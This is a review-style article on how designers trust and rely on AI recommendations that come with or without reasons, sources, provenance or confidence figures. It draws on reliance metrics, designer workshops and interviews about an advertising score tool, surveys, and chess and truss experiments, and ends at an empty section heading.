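# Designers' trust in AI recommendations with and without supporting evidence

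## Trust, reliance and the kinds of support an AI recommendation can carry

Designers of websites, apps and other products now work with AI systems that advise them on which usability problem to fix next, which of two layouts will perform better, and what users want. Only some of these systems show where the advice came from. Researchers in human–computer interaction want to know how designers respond to advice with and without supporting evidence, and whether the evidence helps them accept good advice and reject bad advice. Few experiments have tested this with designers, so much of the relevant research is on members of the public and people in other professions.

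### One recommendation, five displays

For example, a user experience (UX) designer at an online shop, who designs how people use the product, might open the checkout page in an AI assistant. The assistant recommends moving the checkout button above the order summary. The assistant could present this recommendation in any of five ways.

| Display | What the designer sees | What she can check |
|---|---|---|
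| Bare | "Move the checkout button above the order summary." | Nothing beyond the advice itself |
| With a reason | The same line, plus "On a phone, shoppers must scroll past the summary to reach the button." | Whether the reason holds for this page |
| With a citation | The same line, plus a link to a published guideline on checkout pages | Whether the guideline exists and supports the move |
| Traced to the team's own test data | The same line, plus "Five of eight participants in your March test stopped scrolling before they reached the button," with links to the recordings | Whether the recordings show that |
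| With a stated confidence | The same line, plus "87% confident" | Nothing in this one case, only the record over many cases |

An unsupported recommendation comes with no reasons, sources or data. A recommendation with an explanation adds a reason, which can be given in words or by highlighting the relevant part of the page. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that a system can give right advice for a wrong reason and wrong advice for a reason that sounds right. If an AI gives a weak reason for moving a button, a designer therefore can't conclude from that alone that the button should stay where it is.

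A citation is a reference or link to a document that supposedly supports a statement. Wording such as "Research shows that buttons belong higher up" only hints at a source and gives the designer nothing to open. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) measured how often chatbots produce each kind, using two large collections of real conversations. Among answers that contained something a user could check, 31.9% appealed to research, experts or some other outside authority, while 1.33% contained a written-out web address. The gap is wide, although users may have seen more links than the saved transcripts preserved. Biswas and Lin also warn that a link only gives users the chance to inspect a source, which may not support the claim.

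Provenance is a record of the data, documents or examples a recommendation came from and how the system processed them. The guideline in the third display is about checkout pages in general, and a system could attach it after producing the advice. The recordings in the fourth display are specific to this page and these shoppers, and the trace amounts to a claim that the advice was based on them.

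Stated confidence is a different kind of support because it gives no reasons for the recommendation. Its meaning depends on whether the system is calibrated. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) gives the standard interpretation, that when a perfectly calibrated system states a probability of 0.9, the event should happen in roughly nine out of ten similar cases. Neural networks tend to produce figures that are too high, so a raw "87%" may correspond to a much lower success rate. Even a corrected figure can be hard to use. Cao and colleagues asked laypeople to screen skin images for cancer with AI help and found no significant benefit from corrected percentages over raw ones. Presenting the corrected figure as a frequency, such as "nine out of ten similar cases", looked more promising.

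### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's belief that the system will give good advice when the outcome is uncertain. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats it as an attitude that matters most when people cannot fully understand the machine they are using, and later work on AI advice has largely adopted this account. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire. For example, in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked people to rate their agreement with statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" on a seven-point scale.

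Reliance is what the person does with the advice, whether they accept, change or ignore it. An observer can record it without asking the person how they feel. Lee and See note that reliance comes in degrees. For example, a designer may move a button half as far as the AI recommends.

Trust and reliance tend to rise together, but only loosely. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared people's answers on a trust scale with how often they followed an AI's recommendation and found a correlation of 0.425, which means that trust scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

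A designer may follow a tool she distrusts because a rule requires it. In *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI* (Ogawa, Okafuji and colleagues, 2025), staff described having to beat an AI score before they could submit an advertisement. She may also follow the tool because she is short of time or unsure of her own judgement. Schemmer and colleagues compare this to a bank customer who does not trust the adviser but decides that the advice is still the best option available. Conversely, a designer may trust an assistant but reject its advice to change the checkout button, because she knows that shoppers need to read a delivery warning in the summary before they pay. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) concludes that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. People develop trust in a system as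 a whole over time, but they decide whether to rely on it one recommendation at a time.

### When reliance is appropriate

Neither more trust nor more reliance is good in itself, since the advice may be wrong. Calibrated trust is trust that rises and falls with how good the advice is. If the assistant is strong on layout and poor on wording, a designer with calibrated trust expects much from it on the first and little on the second. (Calibrated confidence, described above, is a property of the software. Calibrated trust is a property of the person.)

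Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. A designer can fail at this by accepting incorrect advice (overreliance) or rejecting correct advice (underreliance). Lee and See described similar failures as misuse and disuse of automation.

How often a person accepts advice is a poor measure of how often she accepts wrong advice or rejects right advice. Schoeffer and colleagues give an example in which seven of ten recommendations are right and a person accepts seven, an acceptance rate of 70%. If she accepts the seven right ones and overrides the rest, all ten of her decisions are correct. If she accepts the three wrong ones and four of the right ones, only four are correct.

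Researchers have therefore looked for finer measures. The oldest of those in common use applies to numerical judgements, and psychologists developed it to study human advisers. A person makes a first estimate, receives advice and then makes a final estimate, a procedure that Sniezek and Buckley set out in 1995 under the name judge-advisor system. Harvey and Fischer in 1997 and Yaniv and Kleinberger in 2000 were among the first to express the influence of the advice as a weight:

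**Weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)**

Suppose a UX evaluator, who finds usability problems by watching people use a product, estimates that 20% of shoppers will miss the checkout button. An AI assistant estimates 40%, and she revises her estimate to 25%. Her weight of advice is (25 − 20) / (40 − 20), or 0.25. A weight of 0 would mean that she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean that she adopted it fully. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* describes the measure as capturing relative adjustment towards the advice. In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv inferred such weights from people's answers and found that people tended to give their own opinion more weight than the adviser's.

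The formula doesn't include the true value, so it can't show whether a weight was appropriate. A weight of 0.25 was too low if 38% of shoppers miss the button, but too high if 22% do.

Two further measures take the correct answer into account. *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (2022) introduced them, and Schemmer and colleagues formalized them in full a year later. Both require the person to give an answer before seeing the advice.

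**Relative AI reliance = cases in which the person switches to the AI's right answer / all cases in which her first answer was wrong and the AI's advice was right**

**Relative self-reliance = cases in which the person keeps her right answer / all cases in which her first answer was right and the AI's advice was wrong**

Each ratio runs from 0 to 1. A low first ratio indicates underreliance, and a low second ratio indicates overreliance. Schemmer and colleagues doubt that anyone will reach 1 on both, because some AI errors follow no pattern a person could learn to recognise.

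The ratios leave out every case in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, since nobody can tell whose judgement the person then followed. An older and still common method includes those cases, so an evaluator who starts with a wrong answer, receives the same wrong answer from the AI and keeps it counts as overreliant. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of the 22 experiments used the ratios, ten used the older method and two used a third, so overreliance figures from different papers do not always measure the same behaviour.

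### A worked example with 30 disagreements

Suppose an evaluator and an AI assistant disagree about whether each of 30 possible usability problems is real or a false alarm. The AI is right in 20 cases and the evaluator in the other 10.

When the display gives no reasons, she accepts half the recommendations in each group. The team then tries a display that gives a fluent, confident reason for every recommendation, and her acceptance rises by 30 percentage points in both groups. For comparison, the last column of the table shows a hypothetical display that helps her see which recommendations are sound.

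| | Bare | Persuasive reason | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times she accepts right advice (of 20) | 10 | 16 | 16 |
| Times she accepts wrong advice (of 10) | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Final answers that are right (of 30) | 15 | 18 | 24 |

The persuasive display would probably also raise her trust score, because people who follow advice more often tend to report more trust. A team that ran a survey and counted acceptances would call the display a success, and could even cite three more right answers than before.

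However, she is no better at telling right advice from wrong. She accepted both at the same rate with the bare display, and she still does with the persuasive one. She got three more answers right because the AI happened to be right in two disagreements out of three, so accepting more of its advice meant accepting six more right recommendations and three more wrong ones. If she had been right in 20 cases and the AI in 10, the same change in her behaviour would have reduced her right answers from 15 to 12.

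Schoeffer and colleagues state the general rule. If a person cannot tell right advice from wrong, accepts a share *A* of it, and the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, then her expected share of right answers is

***A* × *p* + (1 − *A*) × (1 − *p*)**

With *A* at 0.8 and *p* at two-thirds, the result is 0.6, or 18 out of 30. If the AI is right more often than not, the result rises steadily with *A* and peaks when she accepts every recommendation, in this case at 20 out of 30. The team could then remove her from the process without changing the result. The useful display exceeds that maximum because it raises one ratio without lowering the other.

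Experiments have produced the same pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But they raised acceptance of both right and wrong advice, with no detectable difference between the two increases, and the paper cautions against interpreting the gain as better discernment.

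The two ratios also need to be read together. Schemmer and colleagues had crowd workers judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with AI advice that was wrong half the time. Workers who saw the advice alone scored about 0.30 on relative AI reliance and 0.72 on relative self-reliance, which means they switched answers about 30% of the time when the advice was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues take the 0.72 as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the similar switching rates suggest that workers were reluctant to change their answers and could hardly tell good advice from bad.

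### Why design is a hard case

Both ratios can be calculated only when the correct answer is known. With hotel reviews, for example, the researcher knows which are genuine and which are fake. But whether a checkout button should move depends on whether the team wants quicker purchases, fewer mistaken orders or a page that works for someone using a screen reader. Competent designers can rank those goals differently and reach different answers without being wrong. Ogawa and colleagues draw this contrast between creative design, with its open-ended goals, and fields such as healthcare and law, where experiments can use cases with known answers. Designers also make many small choices while working on a page, and each one changes what the next piece of advice should be. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes a related difficulty with personal and moral advice, which may have no single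 correct answer against which to score people's reliance.

Results also arrive late. The team learns whether the new position helped only after releasing it, and a rise in sales that month could equally have come from a discount or the season. Even in online advertising, where clicks are an unusually clear measure, designers see the figures only after the advertisement has run. To calibrate her trust, a designer needs to know which past recommendations were good, but in much of her work she gets that feedback slowly or never.

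An experiment on designers therefore has to establish its own correct answers, for instance by planting known usability problems in a page or adopting the majority view of an expert panel. Its measures of overreliance and underreliance can be no more accurate than those answers. Most researchers have studied easier cases. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were laypeople or crowd workers.

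## How designers respond when the AI gives no sources or reasons

The closest evidence comes from two studies of professional designers. In one, UX designers asked questions of chatbots that mostly answered without sources. In the other, an advertising company had its designers work to a score from an AI system that gave no reasons. Neither research team knew which advice was right, so the studies can show how designers felt about unsupported recommendations and what they did with them, but not how often the advice misled them.

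### Senior and junior designers in two workshops

In *UXer-AI Collaboration Process for Enhancing Trust* (2025), Yoon, Kim and colleagues ran two workshops in which UX professionals redesigned the Netflix mobile app with generative AI. The researchers chose Netflix because the participants knew it well and the AI models had plenty of training data about it.

The first workshop had 27 participants with six to 37 years of experience. After an hour of training, they spent three hours on the task and tried eight tools. They asked chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Bard to identify a problem with the app and propose solutions, then used image generators to produce a new design. They posted comments on a shared board as they worked and discussed the experience afterwards in groups of six or seven.

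Yoon and colleagues found eight barriers in these comments. Three came from unfamiliarity with AI. Participants struggled to write prompts, get specific enough results and choose a tool, but these problems eased with practice. Two more were for employers to address, the price of the better tools and company networks that block them.

The last three barriers all concerned evidence. Participants worried that answers were hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. They had no sources to check the answers against, so they could not decide which answer to act on. Yoon and colleagues considered these barriers the most serious because UX designers are supposed to base their decisions on user research.

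"GPT doesn't provide sources, so how can we verify this?" one participant asked. Another thought designers would need A/B tests to find out which answers to trust. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a page to different groups of users and compares the results. This takes more work than checking a source, because the team has to build both versions before it learns whether the advice was good.

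To check the AI with less effort, some participants gave several chatbots the same prompt and looked for a problem that came up more than once. One said it was easier to settle on an issue when ChatGPT and Bard both stressed it. Such agreement is weak evidence, because chatbots learn from much of the same web text. Two of them may repeat a common complaint about Netflix even if it isn't the app's worst problem.

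Many of the senior designers wanted to verify answers but did not know how. During the exercise, they discovered that Bing AI and Wrtn, a Korean service, attached web sources to answers, and that Bard had a button to find similar content on Google. They then started checking answers unprompted.

The second workshop followed the same procedure in less time, with 15 participants who had under three years of experience. Their reactions were more divided. Some found the answers persuasive and rated them highly trustworthy. Others knew about hallucinations and trusted the answers less, but found it cumbersome to check them separately. Yoon and colleagues do not say how many participants fell into each group.

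Some juniors may use an unchecked answer because they believe it, and others because checking is too much trouble. The two groups would answer a trust questionnaire differently but might behave the same way. Yoon and colleagues expected juniors to skip verification for both reasons. They found some support for this in a later round with 20 practitioners that tested TW-AI, a prototype with built-in checks. Three participants said it had not occurred to them to verify answers from ordinary chatbots or look for evidence, although the instructions included a step for doing so.

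The comparison between seniors and juniors rests on comments from two small groups in sessions of different lengths. People in a group discussion also influence each other, so a few confident speakers may have made the seniors look more united than they were. The tools are also old, and Google had already renamed Bard as Gemini when Yoon and colleagues first published the workshop findings in May 2024. Many chatbots now search the web and attach links, so the complaint that ChatGPT gives no sources is partly out of date. Designers may still react the same way to any answer without a source.

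### A score that designers have to beat

Workshop participants could stop using the chatbot, but the designers Ogawa and colleagues studied had to satisfy an AI system every day. An online advertising design company in Japan with about 200 employees has used the system, which the researchers give the pseudonym AdScoreAI, since 2020.

The tool predicts how well an advertisement will perform. Its inputs are the image or video, the text, and the campaign settings, such as where the advertisement will appear and which age groups it targets. A separate neural network processes each of these three inputs. The output is a single number that reflects the company's own combination of measures such as the click-through rate (the share of viewers who click) and the conversion rate (the share who go on to buy or sign up). By 2024 the parent company had trained the model on about 100,000 past advertisements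 and their results.

The designer sees the score but no reasons for it. Next to it, the screen shows the score of a benchmark, the best-performing advertisement now running in the same campaign. Designers call a score above the benchmark a "win" and one below it a "loss". As a basic rule, they must keep revising until they win.

Suppose the benchmark in a campaign for running shoes scores 70 and a designer's three drafts score 58, 66 and 73. She can submit the third. If she thinks the second is better, she has to keep changing it until it passes 70, without knowing whether the photograph, the colours or the wording is lowering its score.

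Designers at the company Ogawa and colleagues studied submit about nine designs a day, which leaves roughly 50 minutes for each. Normally no other designer reviews the work before it goes to the sales department. One designer said they used to ask coworkers for opinions when unsure, but no longer needed to because of the AI's score.

### Who trusted the score and who did not

Ogawa and colleagues interviewed 12 of the company's designers in September and October 2024, for just over an hour each on average. The designers averaged 27 years old and 2.75 years at the company. The interviewers asked how the designers felt about AdScoreAI's score and how they used it. They avoided asking directly whether the designers trusted AdScoreAI, because people mean different things by trust. The paper identifies the designers as P1 to P12.

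P6 trusted the score because it came from a large amount of data and not from anyone's taste. P6 said that designers and sales staff have fixed ideas about what is in fashion, and that a woman in her twenties would struggle to judge what will appeal to men in their sixties. P3 did not believe that data could capture everything about a design, but valued having a score based only on data. P6 and P11 also doubted their own judgement.

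Other designers were put off by the uncertainty. P8 and P11 pointed out that a high score does not guarantee a good result. P12 had seen this happen. Almost every design the company delivers beats the benchmark's score, but not all of them beat the benchmark once they run. P5 distrusted the tool completely. In a project for a female audience, it had given a high score to a picture of the Earth exploding.

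P1 also came to trust the score more with experience, after borrowing elements from the benchmark design and seeing the score rise. But the increase shows only that the score responds in a way a designer can follow. A model that rewarded any resemblance to past successes would also raise the score, whether or not the new advertisement was going to work.

P11 judged the AI by how the advertisements performed after release, which was a better test. P11's trust rose when a high-scoring advertisement did well and fell when one did badly. However, one result is weak evidence about a tool that makes probabilistic predictions, and Ogawa and colleagues recommend showing designers its average performance so that they do not react to every miss.

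Several designers wanted reasons for the scores. P7 wanted to know what made the benchmark strong in order to use the same qualities in revisions. P10 said that without feedback designers could only refine their work by trial and error. P5 complained that "they only reject the design, they don't tell me what is wrong," and felt unable to develop as a designer without comments from people.

The senior designers in the workshops wanted sources so that they could decide whether to believe an answer. The advertising designers had to satisfy the score whether they believed it or not, and mostly wanted reasons so that they could improve a design faster and learn from the result. An explanation could help them do that without helping them decide whether to believe the score. For example, if AdScoreAI reported that larger text would raise the score, P10 would know what to change but not whether larger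 text sells more shoes.

### Following the score without believing in it

All the designers except P6 and P11 were unhappy about the time they spent on small adjustments to get a win. P12 admitted to using "non-essential strategies" when short of time, presumably changes that help the score more than the design.

P9 at first tried to beat the benchmark by as much as possible, believing that a higher score meant a better result. After seeing how the advertisements performed, P9 decided that a high score might not matter much and began to stop as soon as a design passed. P3 also stopped once a design passed, mainly for lack of time, and saw a pass as some assurance that the advertisement would work.

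P9's trust in the AI fell, but P9's designs still had to beat the benchmark, so counting how many passed would not have revealed the drop. Under a rule like this, the rate at which designers satisfy the AI is very weak evidence of what they think of it.

The score did make some parts of the job easier. P12 found it a relief to let the AI choose when there were many projects and little time, and P9 compared it to a decluttering partner who helps throw out ideas. Designers could welcome help choosing between drafts and still resent having to revise a finished design for a few more points.

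### Using the score as a reason

Sales staff at the company sometimes ask designers to explain their choices. P12 found it convenient to say that a choice was based on AI results. P5 could answer "Why this image?" by saying it had a winning score. P6 felt able to assure clients that an advertisement would be effective, and said a high score gave them the confidence to present bold ideas. P1 compared a good score to a seal of approval.

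Designers can use the score to justify a design even though nobody in the conversation can say what produced it. It probably helps that the company already makes the score a condition of submission and that the model learned from real advertising results. A salesperson who questions the score is therefore questioning company policy, not just one designer's taste.

P5 distrusted the tool more than any other designer did, and P5's answer shows that a designer can offer an AI verdict to other people as a reason without finding it convincing herself. Her listeners can't easily tell that she is unconvinced. P6 believed in the score, but a forecast can't support a promise that an advertisement will be effective. P12 had already seen designs with winning scores do worse than the benchmark.

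P12 worried that the AI was doing part of the thinking that designers should do, and P1 thought that designers would be at a disadvantage if they couldn't explain their own choices. On the other hand, P6 might have held back some bold ideas if a personal argument had been the only way to defend them.

A score may carry less weight in other workplaces. In *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities*, Shukla, Bui and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 120 articles by UX practitioners and 62 Reddit posts with their 1,575 comments. One commenter warned that designers who defend a decision with "because AI said so!" will "get smoked". The commenter was describing a debate in which designers have to give adequate reasons for their decisions, whereas staff at the advertising company had agreed in advance to let a number settle the matter. This is only one comment, and Shukla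 and colleagues caution that AI may have written some of the material they collected.

### Why objections did not stop designers from using the advice

In both studies, designers objected to the missing evidence, but this often made little difference to what they did. Some junior designers in the workshops were suspicious of the answers but found checking them too much trouble. P9 and P3 accepted a passing score because of a rule and a lack of time. P5 didn't believe the score but used it to protect against blame.

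None of these designers was entirely free to ignore the AI. Yoon and colleagues assigned the workshop participants to work with it, and the advertising company required its designers to use AdScoreAI. Ogawa and colleagues acknowledge that this rule strongly affected what the designers told them, and that the conflict over small adjustments would not have arisen if use had been voluntary. A freelance designer who doubts a chatbot's advice can discard it, and neither study shows how often that happens.

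The advertising interviews also have a conflict of interest. Both interviewers, and most of the research team, worked for the parent company, which built AdScoreAI. The company's operations manager picked the candidates, who took part during working hours. The team promised that managers would not use the answers in evaluations, but accepts that designers may have held back criticism. Designers who disliked the tool most may also have already left the company. These factors would make the interviews more favourable to AdScoreAI than designers' actual opinions. The complaints about adjustment work, which came from ten of the 12 interviewees, are therefore more convincing than the praise for the tool's objectivity.

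The interviews were also in Japanese, and Japanese speakers often use the words for trust and reliance interchangeably. Ogawa and colleagues had to decide from context which one a designer meant, so some remarks they interpreted as trust in the score may have been about relying on it.

### Surveys of designers' trust in AI output

Surveys reach many more designers than interviews do, but their questions are less precise. The most independent recent one is a university study, Broadbent's *A study of GenAI usage by Design Students* (2026), which surveyed students at the Politecnico di Milano. UX Tools, which publishes a newsletter for designers, ran the open-data survey *State of Prototyping* (2026) and recruited respondents partly through its sponsors. Two other surveys come from vendors. Figma, which makes design software with AI features, published its *2025 AI report* (2025), and *AI has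 made design faster. But is it more defensible?* comes from UserTesting, which sells tools for testing designs with users.

| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Broadbent (university) | 202 design students, autumn 2025 | 18% trust what AI generates and 63% do not |
| UX Tools (industry newsletter) | 1,477 designers and other builders, spring 2026 | 1.4% trust AI output fully without oversight |
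| Figma (vendor) | 2,500 designers and developers, January 2025 | 32% say they can rely on AI output and 40% disagree |
| UserTesting (vendor) | 183 designers in the US and Europe | 47% say AI work "sounds right, but is hard to verify" |

Designers use AI even when they have little trust in it. In Broadbent's survey, 71% of students used it for their studies daily or weekly, and 86% said they changed or edited its output always or most of the time. However, that question was about editing the output to suit their needs, not checking whether it was true, so a student who rewrote a paragraph in her own style could still have left a false statistic in it.

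Broadbent has more direct evidence on checking, from a research course in which 100 students kept journals about their use of AI. All of them said they verified AI-generated sources or summaries by hand, often by discussing them as a group or looking them up in academic databases. Broadbent treats this with caution because the students were writing for a course and may have described what they thought was acceptable. The juniors in Yoon and colleagues' workshops had little more experience than these students, and some admitted that checking was a chore. Both accounts could be true, because students may well check more carefully when a teacher has asked them to record it.

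The UX Tools survey asked how far people trust AI output in their workflow, but its answer options describe how they use it, so the results measure reliance more than trust. The most common answer, at 34.2%, was that they use it for first drafts and edit heavily. Another 29.2% use it only for exploration. About a third would release it to users with some human oversight, 24.7% after a review and 8.1% after minor tweaks. The respondents were volunteers, many of whom already followed a newsletter about design tools, so designers in general may be less comfortable with AI.

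*The Seat and Shape of AI UI*, a University of Maryland thesis, studied ten professional UX designers through diaries and interviews. The designers rarely treated AI output as finished work. Their trust in a tool grew slowly as they used it, particularly when it was transparent and left them in control.

In January 2025, 40% of the designers in Figma's survey said that AI improved the quality of their work. According to UserTesting, the figure in Figma's 2026 report was 91% among designers who use generative AI. The tools improved a great deal in between, which probably explains part of the rise. But the later figure excludes designers who don't use generative AI, who are likely to think less of it, so the two percentages can't measure how much opinion has changed.

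A designer can also believe that AI improves her work without trusting what it produces. If she edits every draft, the final design may be better than she could have made alone, even though she would never have released the draft unedited. Similarly, in UserTesting's own survey, 91% of designers said they worked faster, but only 15% felt much more confident in what they released. UserTesting has an interest in finding low confidence because it sells a remedy for it. Designer Fund (2026), an investor in design-led companies, also found that unreliable output quality was the most common challenge designers reported with AI.

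These surveys do not compare advice that has sources with advice that has none. Most ask about "AI output" in general, which can mean a recommendation, a summary, an image or a block of code. Designers may distrust this output because it lacks sources, because they have caught mistakes in it, or because they dislike how it looks. In Broadbent's survey, 71% said that the risk of inaccurate or invented content discouraged them a lot or a great deal from using AI in their studies. Sources would help with that only if students had time to open them. One practitioner in the material collected by Shukla and colleagues doubted that verification was worthwhile, since it seemed to cancel out the time AI saved.

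## What designers go by when evidence is missing

A designer who gets advice without sources still has to accept, change or ignore it. She can go by how sure she is of her own answer, how well the AI has done so far, or how expert the advice sounds. Of these, researchers have studied self-confidence most closely, largely through two experiments at Carnegie Mellon University in which people received AI suggestions with no explanation.

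### Chess puzzles and self-doubt

In *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) had 100 people who knew the rules of chess solve 30 puzzles with an AI assistant. In each puzzle, participants chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. They found out whether the final move was advantageous, and rated their own ability and the AI's on a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good".

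The researchers changed the AI's accuracy without telling participants. For half the participants, 80% of its suggestions were good in the first 20 puzzles but 20% were good in the last 10. The other half got the less accurate suggestions first. A good suggestion was the best move a chess engine could find, and a bad one was the engine's seventh choice, which always counted as disadvantageous.

Chong and colleagues then modeled how different good and bad experiences changed people's confidence in themselves and in the AI from one puzzle to the next. They found that people's self-confidence, not their confidence in the AI, guided whether they accepted suggestions. Poor AI performance also lowered people's self-confidence, according to *Human designers' dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate*, Carnegie Mellon University's summary of both experiments.

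These two effects can reinforce each other. A player accepts a bad suggestion from the AI, learns that the move was bad and blames herself. She is then less sure of her own choice in the next puzzle, so she accepts the AI's suggestion again. Chong and colleagues describe this as a vicious cycle that keeps people relying on a poor AI.

The feedback may have contributed, because participants learned only whether their final move was good, as *Data on human decision, feedback, and confidence during an artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports. A player who gave up a good move for a bad suggestion never learned that her first choice had been right. Design teams are often in the same position, because unless they run an A/B test, they release one version of a page and never see how the other would have done.

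### The truss experiment

The second experiment is closer to design, although its participants were 100 mechanical engineering students, not UX designers. They came from Carnegie Mellon and the University of California, Berkeley, and all had taken a mechanics course. They worked on trusses, which are frameworks of bars joined at their ends, like the sides of many bridges. In each of 30 problems, a student chose a change to make a truss stronger for its weight, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final decision. As in the chess experiment, the AI's accuracy switched between 80% and 20% after problem 20.

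Nandy, Herrera and Goucher-Lambert (2025), in *Adopting "blackbox" engineering advice*, describe students' confidence in the AI as high at the start, falling quickly with the poor AI and staying stable with the accurate one. The students may have expected good advice and so learned something new only from bad advice. Their self-confidence did not at first depend on the AI's accuracy. After the AI's accuracy switched, self-confidence fell in both groups, including the one whose AI had improved.

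In this experiment, students were more likely to accept a suggestion when they had more confidence in the AI, and less likely when they had more confidence in themselves. The chess finding that only self-confidence mattered therefore did not fully hold for a design task.

### Which kind of confidence matters more

An experiment on the general public had the opposite result to the chess study. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) found that, among 240 US adults, beliefs about an AI's accuracy predicted reliance on it better than self-confidence did.

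The procedures differed in ways that could explain this. The chess players had already chosen a move when they saw the AI's, so they could compare the two. Before seeing the AI's answer, people in Biswas and colleagues' study chose whether to answer a question themselves or let the AI answer it, so they had to rely mostly on their general view of the AI. After every question, they also saw the AI's answer and the correct one, which gave them a much clearer record of its performance than the chess players had. A designer who sketches a layout before asking for advice is more like the chess players, and one who asks the assistant to produce the layout is more like the people who delegated.

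Self-confidence also mattered when people saw specific advice about share prices. In *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025), 121 crowd workers predicted whether a company's shares would rise or fall. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 23% of the time if they were confident in their own and 42% if they were not. The researchers also randomly labelled the AI as either 51% accurate, which is little better than chance, or 80% accurate. The higher label raised acceptance from 16% to 30% when people were confident, but only from 40% to 45% when they were unsure.

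*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* shows a similar pattern in another field. In this 2026 experiment, people who were less confident in their decisions accepted more unexplained advice, with a correlation of −0.669. The link was weaker when the AI added explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### How well self-confidence tracks quality

A designer's self-confidence can help her decide well only if it reflects her ability, and even then she can't use it to judge the AI's ability. Chong, Kotovsky and Cagan (2022) examined this in *Are Confident Designers Good Teammates to Artificial Intelligence?*, using the first 20 truss problems, before the AI's accuracy changed.

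The students gained five points for a helpful action and lost five for a harmful one. Their first choices, made without the AI, would have earned about −35 points on average, so about a third of those choices were right. Students would therefore usually have done better by accepting the AI's suggestions when it was 80% accurate and keeping their own choices when it was 20% accurate.

Students' skill had almost no correlation with how often they accepted suggestions (−0.03 with the accurate AI and −0.04 with the poor one). Self-confidence had no significant connection with acceptance when the AI was accurate. When the AI was poor, less confident students relied on it more for most of the experiment, while more confident students benefited from rejecting bad advice and went on to score higher. Among students with the poor AI, self-confidence mostly had no significant connection with skill,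 so the more confident students were not reliably better engineers.

Chong and colleagues also conclude that students overestimated themselves, but this is less certain because they compared a rating scale with a points score. The average student rated her ability slightly below "neutral", which isn't obviously too high for someone who is right a third of the time.

An AI can also shift the confidence that people use to judge it. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's self-confidence moved towards the confidence the AI expressed, although less so when they learned straight away whether their decisions were correct. Feedback also helped in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, in which members of the public guessed which of two texts a person had written. Participants who got feedback were usually right when they felt certain, while those who got none made the most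 mistakes when they were most certain, and did worse than chance.

Nandy and colleagues studied what engineers do when they cannot tell which of two designs is better. They showed 33 people, mostly engineering students, pairs of jet engine brackets and asked them to choose the better one based on weight and stiffness. An AI recommended one bracket in each pair. When one bracket was better overall, participants followed the AI a median of 57% of the time, although it was right in 71% of these cases. When the two were equally good and the AI's choice was random, the median rose to 78%. Participants relied on the AI most when the trade-off was hard to assess, for instance when one bracket was much lighter and the other much stiffer.

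Following the AI did no harm in those cases, because either bracket was a reasonable choice. But the participants were treating a random choice as if it contained information. In a second experiment, which added manufacturing time as a third criterion, the pattern disappeared, and participants without explanations followed random suggestions a median of 45% of the time. Doubt alone may therefore not be enough to make engineers follow an AI.

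### The AI's record so far

An AI's record is a better guide to its quality than a designer's self-confidence, if she can find out which past recommendations were right. Biswas and colleagues measured how well people learn from such a record under nearly ideal conditions. Participants completed ten rounds of each of three tasks with a simulated AI that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel plans and 90% on questions about pictures. After each round, they saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

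The researchers compared these estimates with an ideal learner, whose belief changes after each answer by this amount:

**Change in belief = (outcome − current belief) / (*n* + *t*)**

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *t* is the number of answers seen so far. The number *n* measures how firmly the person held her first belief, counted in imagined earlier answers.

Suppose a designer initially believes that an assistant is right half the time, as firmly as if she had already seen four answers. If its first answer is wrong, her estimate should change by (0 − 0.5) / (4 + 1) = −0.1, to 40%. Biswas and colleagues found that people moved in the right direction but only about half as far, which would leave her at about 45%.

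People also carried their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. For every ten points higher someone rated the AI at the end of one task, they rated it three to four points higher at the start of the next. This was misleading in the experiment because the AI's accuracy on one task had no bearing on its accuracy on the next, although some carryover may be sensible when good work on one task hints at good work on another. A designer could be misled in the same way by an assistant that is excellent at correcting button labels but poor at predicting what shoppers will buy.

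Designers rarely get feedback this quickly or clearly. Even the advertising designers whom Ogawa and colleagues interviewed had to wait for campaign results. Designers also tend to have a one-sided view of an assistant's track record, because they seldom see results for advice they rejected.

Even accurate feedback takes time to accumulate. An assistant that is right 80% of the time has about an 88% chance of getting at least seven out of ten recommendations right, while one that is right 60% of the time has about a 38% chance. A designer who has seen seven successes in ten therefore can't be sure which of the two she is using, and it might take her months to collect ten clear results.

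### Five sessions with two assistants

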